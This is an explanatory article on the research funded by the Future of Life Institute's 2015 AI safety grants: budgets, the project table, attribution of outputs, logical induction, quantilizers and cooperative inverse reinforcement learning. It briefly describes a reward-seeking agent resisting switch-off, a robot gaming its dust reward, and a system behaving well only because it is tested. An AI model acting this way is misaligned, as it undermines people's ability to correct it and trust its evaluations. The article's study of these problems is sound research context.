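# Research produced by the 2015 Future of Life Institute AI safety grants

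## The 37 projects and how their outputs can be traced

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston-based non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a grant competition for research on keeping artificial intelligence safe and beneficial. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, announced the 37 winning teams on July 1 in *And the winners are…* (2015). Each grant had a principal investigator, the researcher who held the money and was responsible for how it was spent. According to FLI's press release, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, most projects were to start in September 2015, and the longest would last three years.

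Most of the money came from Elon Musk, who had pledged $10 million to FLI in January 2015. Up to $6 million of that was for this round, in equal parts over three years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it expected more good proposals than Musk's share could fund. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists 32 research projects, which received about $4.76 million in total, and a new AI policy centre shared between Oxford and Cambridge, which received $1.5 million. Four conference and education grants received the remaining $449,000.

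FLI's 2015 annual report gives a total of $7.1 million for the grants, while a later FLI web page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. Neither explains the difference, and the individual awards add up to $6,704,830. The higher total is close to the $7.19 million available from the two donors. The lower one may be what FLI eventually paid out. Spending charts in the 2015 report, the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) and the *FLI 2017 Annual Report* (2018) imply that about $6 million had gone to research grants by the end of 2017, with third-year instalments still to come.

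### Basic ideas

Much of the research concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that trades shares or steers a car. Designers often state the goal as a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that led to higher rewards. In the standard formulation, it looks for a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

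That sum includes only what the reward function scores. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each gram of dust it collects scores highest by dumping the dust and collecting it again. Alignment is the problem of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, which may differ from what they wrote down. Making an agent corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off, is a separate problem. A simple reward-seeking agent has a reason to resist being switched off, because it usually collects no more reward afterwards.

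Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. This is useful because people can often show what they want more easily than they can specify it. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A function that scores every outcome zero fits all behaviour, since no action is then better than any other. Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, especially about how well the person plans. A driver who takes the long way home may enjoy the view or may not know the shortcut. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out in the project summary published by the Future of Life Institute that humanity's failure so far to cure cancer is no evidence that people do not care about it.

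Another group of projects dealt with models that learn to make predictions from examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In one well-studied form, covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(y | x), stays the same. A medical model trained on young patients and used on old ones may face covariate shift, or a worse problem if the same symptoms mean something different in old age. Percy Liang of Stanford gave the example of a driving system that performs well in most conditions but arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster. Such failures often go unnoticed because the model keeps making predictions with no sign that its training no longer applies.

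Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification. A proof covers every case the specification describes, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon had already used a verification tool, KeYmaera, to analyse the safety of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, though with considerable effort. A proof cannot show that the specification was the right one. In its call for proposals, reprinted on its programme page, the Future of Life Institute distinguished verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?").

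### The projects

The table groups the grants by their main kind of work, judged from the proposals. Some projects fit more than one group. Vincent Conitzer's team at Duke, for example, planned to survey people's moral judgements and to use the results in game theory and machine learning. The amounts are those FLI recommended in 2015. The last column shows whether the 2016 or 2017 annual report lists any publications for the grant.

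| Principal investigator | Project | Kind of work | Award | In FLI's lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Systems that act as a human overseer would have acted | Theory | $50,000 | Neither |
| Benja Fallenstein, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Toy models and formal foundations for alignment | Theory | $250,000 | 2016 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Learning human values; the limits of human and machine reasoning | Theory | $342,727 | Both |
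| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Teaching machines human-like moral concepts | Theory | $20,000 | Neither |
| Bas Steunebrink, IDSIA | Self-improving systems that test their changes by experience | Theory | $196,650 | Both |
| Adrian Weller, Cambridge | AI agents that police other AI agents | Theory | $50,000 | Neither |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Detecting situations that designers did not foresee | Algorithms | $200,000 | 2016 |
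| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Probability estimates with guaranteed accuracy | Algorithms | $250,000 | Both |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Inferring preferences from people who plan imperfectly | Algorithms | $227,212 | Both |
| Fuxin Li, Georgia Tech | Predicting when an image-recognition network will be wrong | Algorithms | $121,642 | 2017 |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting failure and withstanding changed conditions | Algorithms | $255,160 | Both |
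| Long Ouyang, Theiss Research | Programs written automatically from a user's examples | Algorithms | $99,750 | 2017 |
| David Parkes, Harvard | Incentives and privacy among many AI systems | Algorithms | $200,000 | Both |
| Francesca Rossi, Padova | Ethical constraints in joint human and machine decisions | Algorithms | $275,000 | Both |
| Benjamin Rubinstein, Melbourne | Tools for testing learning systems against attackers | Algorithms | $98,532 | Neither |
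| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Robots that explain their actions | Algorithms | $200,000 | 2016 |
| Daniel Weld, Washington | Ethical limits on planning programs | Algorithms | $200,000 | Neither |
| Brian Ziebart, Illinois at Chicago | Cautious prediction under distribution shift | Algorithms | $134,247 | Both |
| Alex Aiken, Stanford | Machine-learning programs with proofs of correctness | Proved software | $100,813 | 2017 |
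| Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | Proof software for agents that reason about changing themselves | Proved software | $36,750 | Neither |
| André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | Cheaper safety proofs for cars, aircraft and robots | Proved software | $200,000 | Both |
| Vincent Conitzer, Duke | Building human moral judgement into AI | Studies of people | $200,000 | Both |
| Seth Herd, Colorado | Stability of brain-like motivation as a network learns | Simulation | $98,400 | Neither |
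| Michael Webb, Stanford | Taxes and subsidies on the way to an automated economy | Economic model | $76,318 | Neither |
| Michael Wellman, Michigan | Trading programs and the stability of markets | Simulation | $200,000 | Both |
| Seth Baum, Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Risk diagrams of the routes to superintelligence | Forecasts | $100,000 | 2016 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, Centre for Effective Altruism | Choosing between near-term and long-term safety work | Forecasts | $119,670 | Neither |
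| Katja Grace, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI Impacts, a website on when and how advanced AI may arrive | Forecasts | $49,310 | Neither |
| Bart Selman, Cornell | What complexity theory implies about superhuman AI | Forecasts | $24,950 | Neither |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Legal liability for harm by autonomous systems | Policy analysis | $116,974 | Both |
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Research centre on long-term AI policy | Policy analysis | $1,500,000 | 2016 |
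| Heather Roff, Denver | Meaningful human control of weapons | Policy analysis | $136,918 | Neither |
| Michael Wooldridge, Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | Policy analysis | $125,000 | 2016 |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Reasoning workshop for AI students | Education | $111,757 | Neither |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | Summer programme for gifted school pupils | Education | $88,050 | Neither |
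| Moshe Vardi, Rice | Summit on AI and the future of work | Meetings | $69,000 | Neither |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops joining engineers, lawyers and ethicists | Meetings | $180,000 | Neither |

Roff's grant was on meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep a real, informed say over weapons' use of force. The twelve algorithms projects received the largest share of the round, about $2.26 million. Christiano's $50,000 and Grace's $49,310 were among the smallest awards, so grant size is a poor guide to how ambitious a project's question was.

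### Tying an output to a grant

An output of the round is a paper, tool, dataset, course or report that FLI lists under the 2015 programme or that includes an acknowledgement of a 2015 FLI grant. Anything else by the same people, and anything that others built on an output, is later work. This distinction depends on FLI's records and authors' acknowledgements, both of which have faults.

FLI's web page lists 43 numbered publications under the heading "Selection of Publications", none later than 2016. The 2016 annual report has nearly the same list and gives the grant behind almost every paper. The report gives the total as 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers", a figure Open Philanthropy repeated in its later review of the results, but the report's list has 42 entries. Several of these had not been peer reviewed in the ordinary sense, including preprints, a technical report from Bostrom's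 institute and a paper with no date or place of publication. In October 2016, the *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* had given the total as 45.

The 2017 annual report has a second list, sorted by investigator. It includes an analysis of when a robot would let a person switch it off and a method for tracing a model's prediction back to the training examples that influenced it, neither of which is on the web page. This list is less strict than the first. The report's text gives a total of 33 papers for 2017, but the list has 43 entries. Some are repeats from the year before, others were still under review or in preparation, and one is a magazine article.

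The clearest error is item 26 on the web page, "Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement", by Eric Nivel and colleagues. It is a Reykjavik University technical report dated 2013, two years before FLI awarded the grants, so none of them can have paid for it. It was probably listed as groundwork for Steunebrink's project, since Nivel later co-wrote a paper with Steunebrink that FLI credits to that grant. The 2016 annual report omits the 2013 report. The rule above would count it as an output, but it is better treated as background.

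That case is easy to identify from its date, but others are harder. Ermon's group posted a paper on approximating probabilities in October 2015, about a month after most projects were due to start, and much of the work must have predated the grant. Money that arrives late in the research may still pay for its completion, but it did not prompt the idea. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found other funders.

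The lists also leave things out. Sixteen of the 37 grants have no publication in either annual report. Four of these were for teaching or meetings and were not meant to produce papers, but the other twelve include those of Christiano, Grace, Roff, Kumar and Weld. Projects with no publications listed may still have produced work, since Grace planned to publish on a website and Roff promised a public dataset of weapons. FLI also credits each paper to a single grant, so Rubinstein has no entry of his own even though he co-wrote two papers on privacy listed under Parkes. The web page separately lists software, courses and workshops, including major contributions to KeYmaera X (the successor to Platzer's earlier tool) and an online textbook on inverse reinforcement learning from Evans's project.

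Acknowledgements can fill some of these gaps if they identify the grant. FLI opened a second competition in December 2017, so an acknowledgement that names only FLI could refer to either round. For example, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) credits FLI grant "RFP2-154", which appears to refer to the second request for proposals. The same paragraph thanks more than half a dozen other funders. Even a correct acknowledgement therefore shows that FLI contributed, but not how much of the work depended on its funding.

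### Three kinds of influence

Whether an output mattered afterwards is a separate question, and the answer depends on the kind of influence. The most demanding kind is reuse, where a later researcher applies the theorem, runs the algorithm, builds on the code or analyses the dataset. Reuse leaves evidence in the later work itself. Citation counts combine reuse with other mentions. An engineer who proves a controller safe with KeYmaera X has reused the tool, but an author who cites a paper about it as related work may not have.

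Adoption of an idea is a looser form of influence. Researchers can take up a way of posing a problem while discarding the original mathematics, and a proposal can spread through essays and conversation before anyone publishes a formal result. A grant with no listed paper could therefore still have had a large effect. Claims of this kind of influence are also the easiest to get wrong, because several people often reach similar ideas at about the same time. A convincing claim needs evidence that one idea came from the other, such as an explicit credit or a shared author, as well as a resemblance.

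The last kind is a researcher's later career. FLI intended this one, since its call for proposals listed "the part a grant may play in career development" among its award criteria. A small grant can give a young researcher time to move into a new field, and the work that follows may be far more important than the work the grant paid for. But it is very hard to tell how much of that later work is due to the grant. Russell was a leading figure in AI long before 2015, and several other investigators were already working on safety when they applied. Their later achievements are stronger evidence that FLI chose capable people than that its money changed what they did.

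## Theory of reasoning and self-modifying machines

Benja Fallenstein's grant paid for work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. In its project summary, MIRI compared its plans to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, long before spaceflight. MIRI wanted similarly idealised results for machines that reason about themselves, about other machines and about a world that contains them.

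### Why a machine that relies on proof cannot trust its successor

Suppose an agent acts only after proving that the action is safe. It reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules rich enough for arithmetic. The agent considers building a more capable successor that follows the same policy and also reasons in T. It cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, since a successor that predictable would add little. So it has to argue in general that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe.

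The argument fails at its last step. Here □φ means "T proves φ". The agent needs T to prove □φ → φ for every φ of the form "action a is safe". By Löb's theorem (1955), T can prove □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. If T proved □φ → φ for every action, it would therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that T is consistent, which a consistent T cannot prove.

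An agent that cannot prove its own proof system sound can give its successor a weaker system that it can prove sound. But that successor must give the next one a still weaker system, so each generation can prove less than the last. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

### Logical induction

One response is to settle for justified confidence instead of proof. Ordinary probability theory does not help much, because it does not allow for uncertainty about logic. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as any claim that implies it, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

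In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners that need time to work out whether logical statements are true. The acknowledgements list grant 2015-144576 from FLI's first round.

The idea is to treat beliefs as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30%. On day n, each sentence φ has a market price Pₙ(φ), and Dₙ is the set of sentences a theorem prover has proved so far.

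The traders are computer programs that read the history of prices each day and place orders to buy or sell. A trader must compute its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

Most sentences are undecided on any given day, so there has to be some way to value a trader's holdings. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every "plausible world", meaning every assignment of true and false that is consistent with Dₙ by elementary logic. If Xᵢ is the trade made on day i (shares bought, less cash paid), the trader's possible net worth on day n is the set of values

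W(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ), for every world W plausible on day n.

A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so the trader risks a limited amount but can gain without limit. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the prover establishes it on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. By day 9 it has spent $4.50, all of which it loses in a plausible world where the sentence is false. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world. By day 100 the trader has paid $50 for shares worth $100. It exploits the market because its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever and it never risked more than $4.50.

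A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither one separately, and the market sells φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5. Once the prover establishes "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

In the first example, the trader's eventual profit is the sum of the daily gaps between the price and $1, so the market satisfies the criterion only if that sum is finite. But the criterion doesn't limit how long the price can stay wrong. A market could price the sentence at 50 cents for a million days before correcting the price and still satisfy the criterion. This lack of a time limit is the main weakness of the approach, and it applies to every guarantee below.

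The first guarantee is that prices converge. If the price of φ kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever while holding only one share at a time. No efficient trader can do this in a market that meets the criterion, so the price must settle. Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0.

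Prices can also become accurate long before proofs are found. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but runs ever more slowly on larger inputs. The statement "on input n it outputs 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but slow to check when n is large. For all large enough n, the market gives this statement a probability close to 1 by day n, even if the prover needs vastly longer to confirm it.

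Calibration means that about 80% of the statements a reasoner considers 80% likely turn out to be true. A logical inductor (a market that meets the criterion) is calibrated in the long run on any efficiently generated series of decidable statements, provided the proportion of true ones converges. If the proportion keeps fluctuating, the market is only guaranteed to come close to calibration repeatedly, and may look badly calibrated in between. For digits of π too remote to predict efficiently, the market eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7".

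Self-trust, the property closest to MIRI's original problem, means that the market treats later changes in its beliefs as justified. Roughly, its current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is at least about p.

Any such result must avoid a paradox. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and worth buying, and otherwise χ is false and worth selling. The continuity rule removes the contradiction, because a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. Over a series of such sentences, the market's prices converge on 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

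The market also assigns high probability to bounded claims about T's consistency. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it gives on day n to the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. If T is arithmetic, it can neither prove nor refute the unrestricted claim that it is consistent, and the market's probability for that claim converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

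Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to compute such a market. On day n the algorithm takes the first n programs from a list of all efficient traders, gives each a range of fixed budgets, and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2⁻ⁿ in any world. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, again because of continuity. The combined trader can therefore gain no more than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1 in total. Since it could exploit the market if any single trader could, no efficient trader can exploit the market.

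The algorithm searches for prices by brute force, and its running time depends heavily on the order in which it lists traders and candidate prices. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote of its "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". No logical inductor can have computable convergence bounds. Suppose a program could calculate, for every threshold below $1, a date by which the price of any given theorem would have risen above it. Unprovable sentences settle below $1, so checking prices against these dates would eventually reveal whether any given sentence was provable. No program can do that for a system as strong as arithmetic.

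Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) published a shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, which lists twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians had wanted from a reasoner about logic. They designed the algorithm to satisfy only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow from these. The longer paper lists other properties that the algorithm lacks, including efficiency and the ability to direct its effort at questions that matter for a decision. Lacking the second is a serious problem for a self-modifying agent, because the agent has a theory of when to trust its future beliefs but no rule for deciding which successor to build.

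### Programs that reason about one another

Löb's theorem can also help machines cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, one simple method is for each to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but then even a trivial difference in their code makes both defect.

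Barasz and five co-authors (2014) studied programs that look for proofs about each other. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, let φ be "both cooperate". If φ had a proof, each would find it and cooperate, which would make φ true. So □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") is provable. By Löb's theorem φ is provable too, and both cooperate. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

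These FairBots search through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch explained in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that a FairBot that searches only proofs up to some maximum length can show that a short proof of cooperation would make it cooperate. Löb's theorem requires it to show this for a proof of any length, which it cannot do.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, closed the gap by proving a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches. The theorem concerns a family of statements p(k), where k measures the resources available. If T proves for every k that a sufficiently short proof of p(k) would make p(k) true, and the permitted length grows fast enough with k, then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Bounded FairBots therefore cooperate once their limits are high enough. The *Journal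 of Symbolic Logic* published a revised version in 2019. However, according to a 2021 note on the paper by Barasz and co-authors, not all of its results had been proved for bounded agents.

Most agents cannot read each other's code and have to learn from behaviour. An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule will learn to predict the others if it initially gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies they actually use. This condition is hard to meet because the others are learning too. The best response to a set of strategies is usually more complicated than anything in the set, so agents that play best responses use strategies to which the others gave no probability.

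*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It starts with the set of all strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set. This is no longer true once the set includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

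To find a much larger set that keeps it, they used a reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that takes a program M, an input x and a number p, and reports whether M outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p. A program may consult the oracle about itself, so it could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then output the less likely one. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle may give either answer when the true probability equals p.

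With such an oracle, Leike and colleagues built a set that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also proved that some reflective oracle is "limit computable", meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when a guess is good enough.

When the environment is unknown, agents may still play badly even if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. An agent that suspects a door leads to disaster may never open it, and so never learn that the suspicion was wrong. The main theorem therefore concerns agents that use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random, weighted by current beliefs, and acting for a while as if it were true. Such agents converge on an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone.

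MIRI's *New paper* (2016) presented this as resolving a longstanding open problem in game theory. The forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem* also treats it as significant progress, but notes that Thompson sampling gives up many long stretches of play to exploration before it converges. This is a serious drawback in a world where one bad experiment can be fatal.

### Limiting how hard a machine optimises

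In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, who also worked on logical induction and the grain of truth, proposed a method that needs no oracle. A machine that chooses the highest-scoring of all possible actions may find one that exploits a mistake in the score, so a quantilizer chooses at random from among the high-scoring actions.

It needs a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability, for instance how often a person would choose it. Rank the actions by score and keep the best ones until their probabilities under γ add up to a fraction q. Then choose among these in proportion to γ. Each action that remains becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest drop to zero. (An action on the boundary may keep only part of its probability.) If Q(a) is the new probability of action a, then

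Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every a.

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that action a does. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

expected harm under Q = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under γ.

With q = 0.01, the machine chooses from the top 1% of actions, and its expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. This limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or how the score is wrong. If one action in 100,000 from the base distribution is disastrous, the machine's risk of a disastrous action is at most one in 1,000.

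The guarantee is useful only if disastrous actions are rare among the base actions. If one in 50 is disastrous, the bound on the probability of disaster is 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The worst case is also realistic, because actions that cheat the score tend to be concentrated in the top 1%. The factor can also compound, so that two such choices in a row make a particular harmful pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as before. Treating a whole plan as one action keeps the factor at 100, but the machine then gets only a top-1% plan instead of a top-1% choice at every step.

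Best-of-n sampling, a common way of using language models, has the same kind of bound. If a model generates 100 answers and the one with the highest score is kept, no answer is more than 100 times as likely to be the result as it would be in a single draw. This resemblance does not show that the engineers who use the method got it from Taylor.

Quantilizers limit the damage from a bad goal but do not make a machine accept correction. MIRI had also promised better models of corrigible agents, but the grant round's best-known result on corrigibility, the off-switch game, came from Russell's group.

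### Two attempts to get beyond pen and paper

Ramana Kumar of Cambridge set out to turn some of this theory into software. Researchers had proposed partial ways around the Löbian obstacle on paper, and Kumar planned to implement toy agents that used them to reason about changing themselves. Kumar intended to use an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof while a person guides it.

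In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, presented in August 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar had already given the theorem prover HOL4 a principle of the troublesome form "if φ is provable, then φ". To do so, they had to assume the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that standard set theory cannot prove there is one. They then extended the method to systems that replace themselves, which required an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions. The trust therefore has to come from axioms that the prover cannot justify.

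That paper came too early for the grant to have prompted it, and FLI lists nothing later from Kumar's project. There is therefore little evidence that the grant did more than continue work already under way.

Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, thought relying on proof was a mistake, and gave three reasons in the proposal. Proofs depend on idealised descriptions of the world and of the constraints designers want to impose. The Löbian obstacle erodes trust between generations of the machine. Finally, a useful self-modification has to be found before it can be proved safe, and finding one takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search. A Future of Life Institute article reports a related worry, that the approach puts too much responsibility on designers and too much faith in the proof.

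Steunebrink's alternative was "experience-based AI". Such a system makes many small, tentative and reversible additions to itself without first trying to prove anything about them. It gives an addition more influence as experience supports it, and drops it if experience counts against it. Safety then depends largely on how people train and test the system as it grows. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017), a set of slides for a January workshop, therefore distinguished the people who build an AI system from those who teach it.

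The objection to proofs is sound, since a theorem about an inaccurate model guarantees little. But a change that does harm only in rare conditions can pass every test, and once the harm occurs, it may be permanent even if the change can be undone. A capable system might also behave well because it is being tested. Experience can show that a change has worked so far, but MIRI was asking for more than that.

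The proposal promised a widely applicable method for controlling the growth of such systems. The project's publications were mainly conceptual, setting out the design and beginning a theory of how to test what a system has understood. Before the grant, the group had a working prototype, described in the 2013 Reykjavik report, which had learned to hold a conversation with people by watching others do it.

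### MIRI's change of course and the work that continued

MIRI eventually lost confidence in this kind of research. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would take priority over technical work, because MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. That June, MIRI's newsletter reported that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, was leaving to continue its work independently. MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough.

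This judgement was about time and does not imply that the theorems were wrong or the questions misguided. It would apply equally to any research that needs decades. Outside opinion had once been more favourable. Open Philanthropy expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research when it gave the institute $500,000 in 2016. A year later it awarded $3.75 million, citing among its reasons a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher it respected.

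Garrabrant and colleagues did not expect anyone to run their logical induction algorithm. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which combines every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, but practical programs also combine many predictors and give more weight to the accurate ones. Logical induction might likewise lead to practical ways to keep a system's beliefs consistent. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that useful methods can resemble an ideal theory. Evidence that Solomonoff's theory had led people to those methods would make it a stronger defence of the algorithm.

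The grain of truth result has the clearest follow-up. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reworks it in detail. In a post about the paper, Wyeth described it as mostly an expansion of the earlier definitions and algorithms, with some new results. The paper builds directly on the earlier work, but two of its four authors, Leike and Taylor, also worked on the original result, so it is weak evidence that the idea has spread.

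Alexander Meulemans and colleagues worked on the same problem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agents predict their own actions as well as what they will observe, which lets them reason about other agents that run similar algorithms and cooperate in new ways.

Researchers have also remained interested in cooperation between programs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) lists proof-searching programs as one known remedy for the fragility of exact-copy tests, and studies an alternative in which each program decides what to do by simulating its opponent.

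## Theory of machines that are uncertain what people want

Stuart Russell's project at Berkeley started from the idea that a machine should aim to satisfy a person's preferences, while initially unsure what they are, rather than pursue a fixed goal set by its designers. The project abstract published by the Future of Life Institute had already described the core of the work as a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning. The main result was therefore close to what the team had proposed, which is stronger evidence for the grant's role than an acknowledgement alone.

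### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it. The first is that a robot that watched people get their morning coffee would end up wanting coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of maximizing the person's reward. The second is harder to fix. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible while the robot looks on, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are.

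"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes the problem as a game between a human and a robot. The game starts with a randomly drawn state of the world and a parameter θ, also drawn at random, which represents what the human wants. Both players know how likely each θ is, but only the human sees its actual value. At each step, both choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state and aᴴ and aᴿ are the human's and robot's actions. The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards. Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so designers don't have to add either as a goal.

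In 2014 Alan Fern and colleagues had already studied an assistant that does not know its user's goal, but they treated the user as part of the environment, so their model could not explain why a user would teach the assistant. Researchers now call such models assistance games.

An example from the paper shows how teaching differs from doing the task well. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

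Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, act on the average θ in that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, they are worth 1, but the robot infers that the person values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

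In general, starting with two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and starting with one of each leads to 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, whereas the expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5. So even when the robot expects an expert demonstration, the person can sometimes achieve a higher total by giving a different one.

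Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the others may have seen. Here only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that plans without seeing the full state of its world. As a result, the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, without remembering the history of the game.

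The single-agent problem is still difficult. With three human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. The new method still finds the optimum and no longer requires the human to be perfectly rational. In the larger games it could solve, the human taught and the robot interpreted the human's actions as teaching.

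The 2016 paper also included an experiment in which a simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 features of the grid, and the team drew 500 reward functions at random. They compared an expert demonstration, which collected as much reward as possible, with an instructive one computed to help the robot infer the reward function. The expert typically went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstration also visited other good areas and led to better results on every measure, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true function.

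The experiment involved no people, and its simulated teacher knew the robot's learning algorithm. It therefore confirms that better demonstrations exist, but not that people give them. Optimal solutions to the game are similarly idealised because they assume that the human and robot have coordinated their policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this "clearly infeasible in reality".

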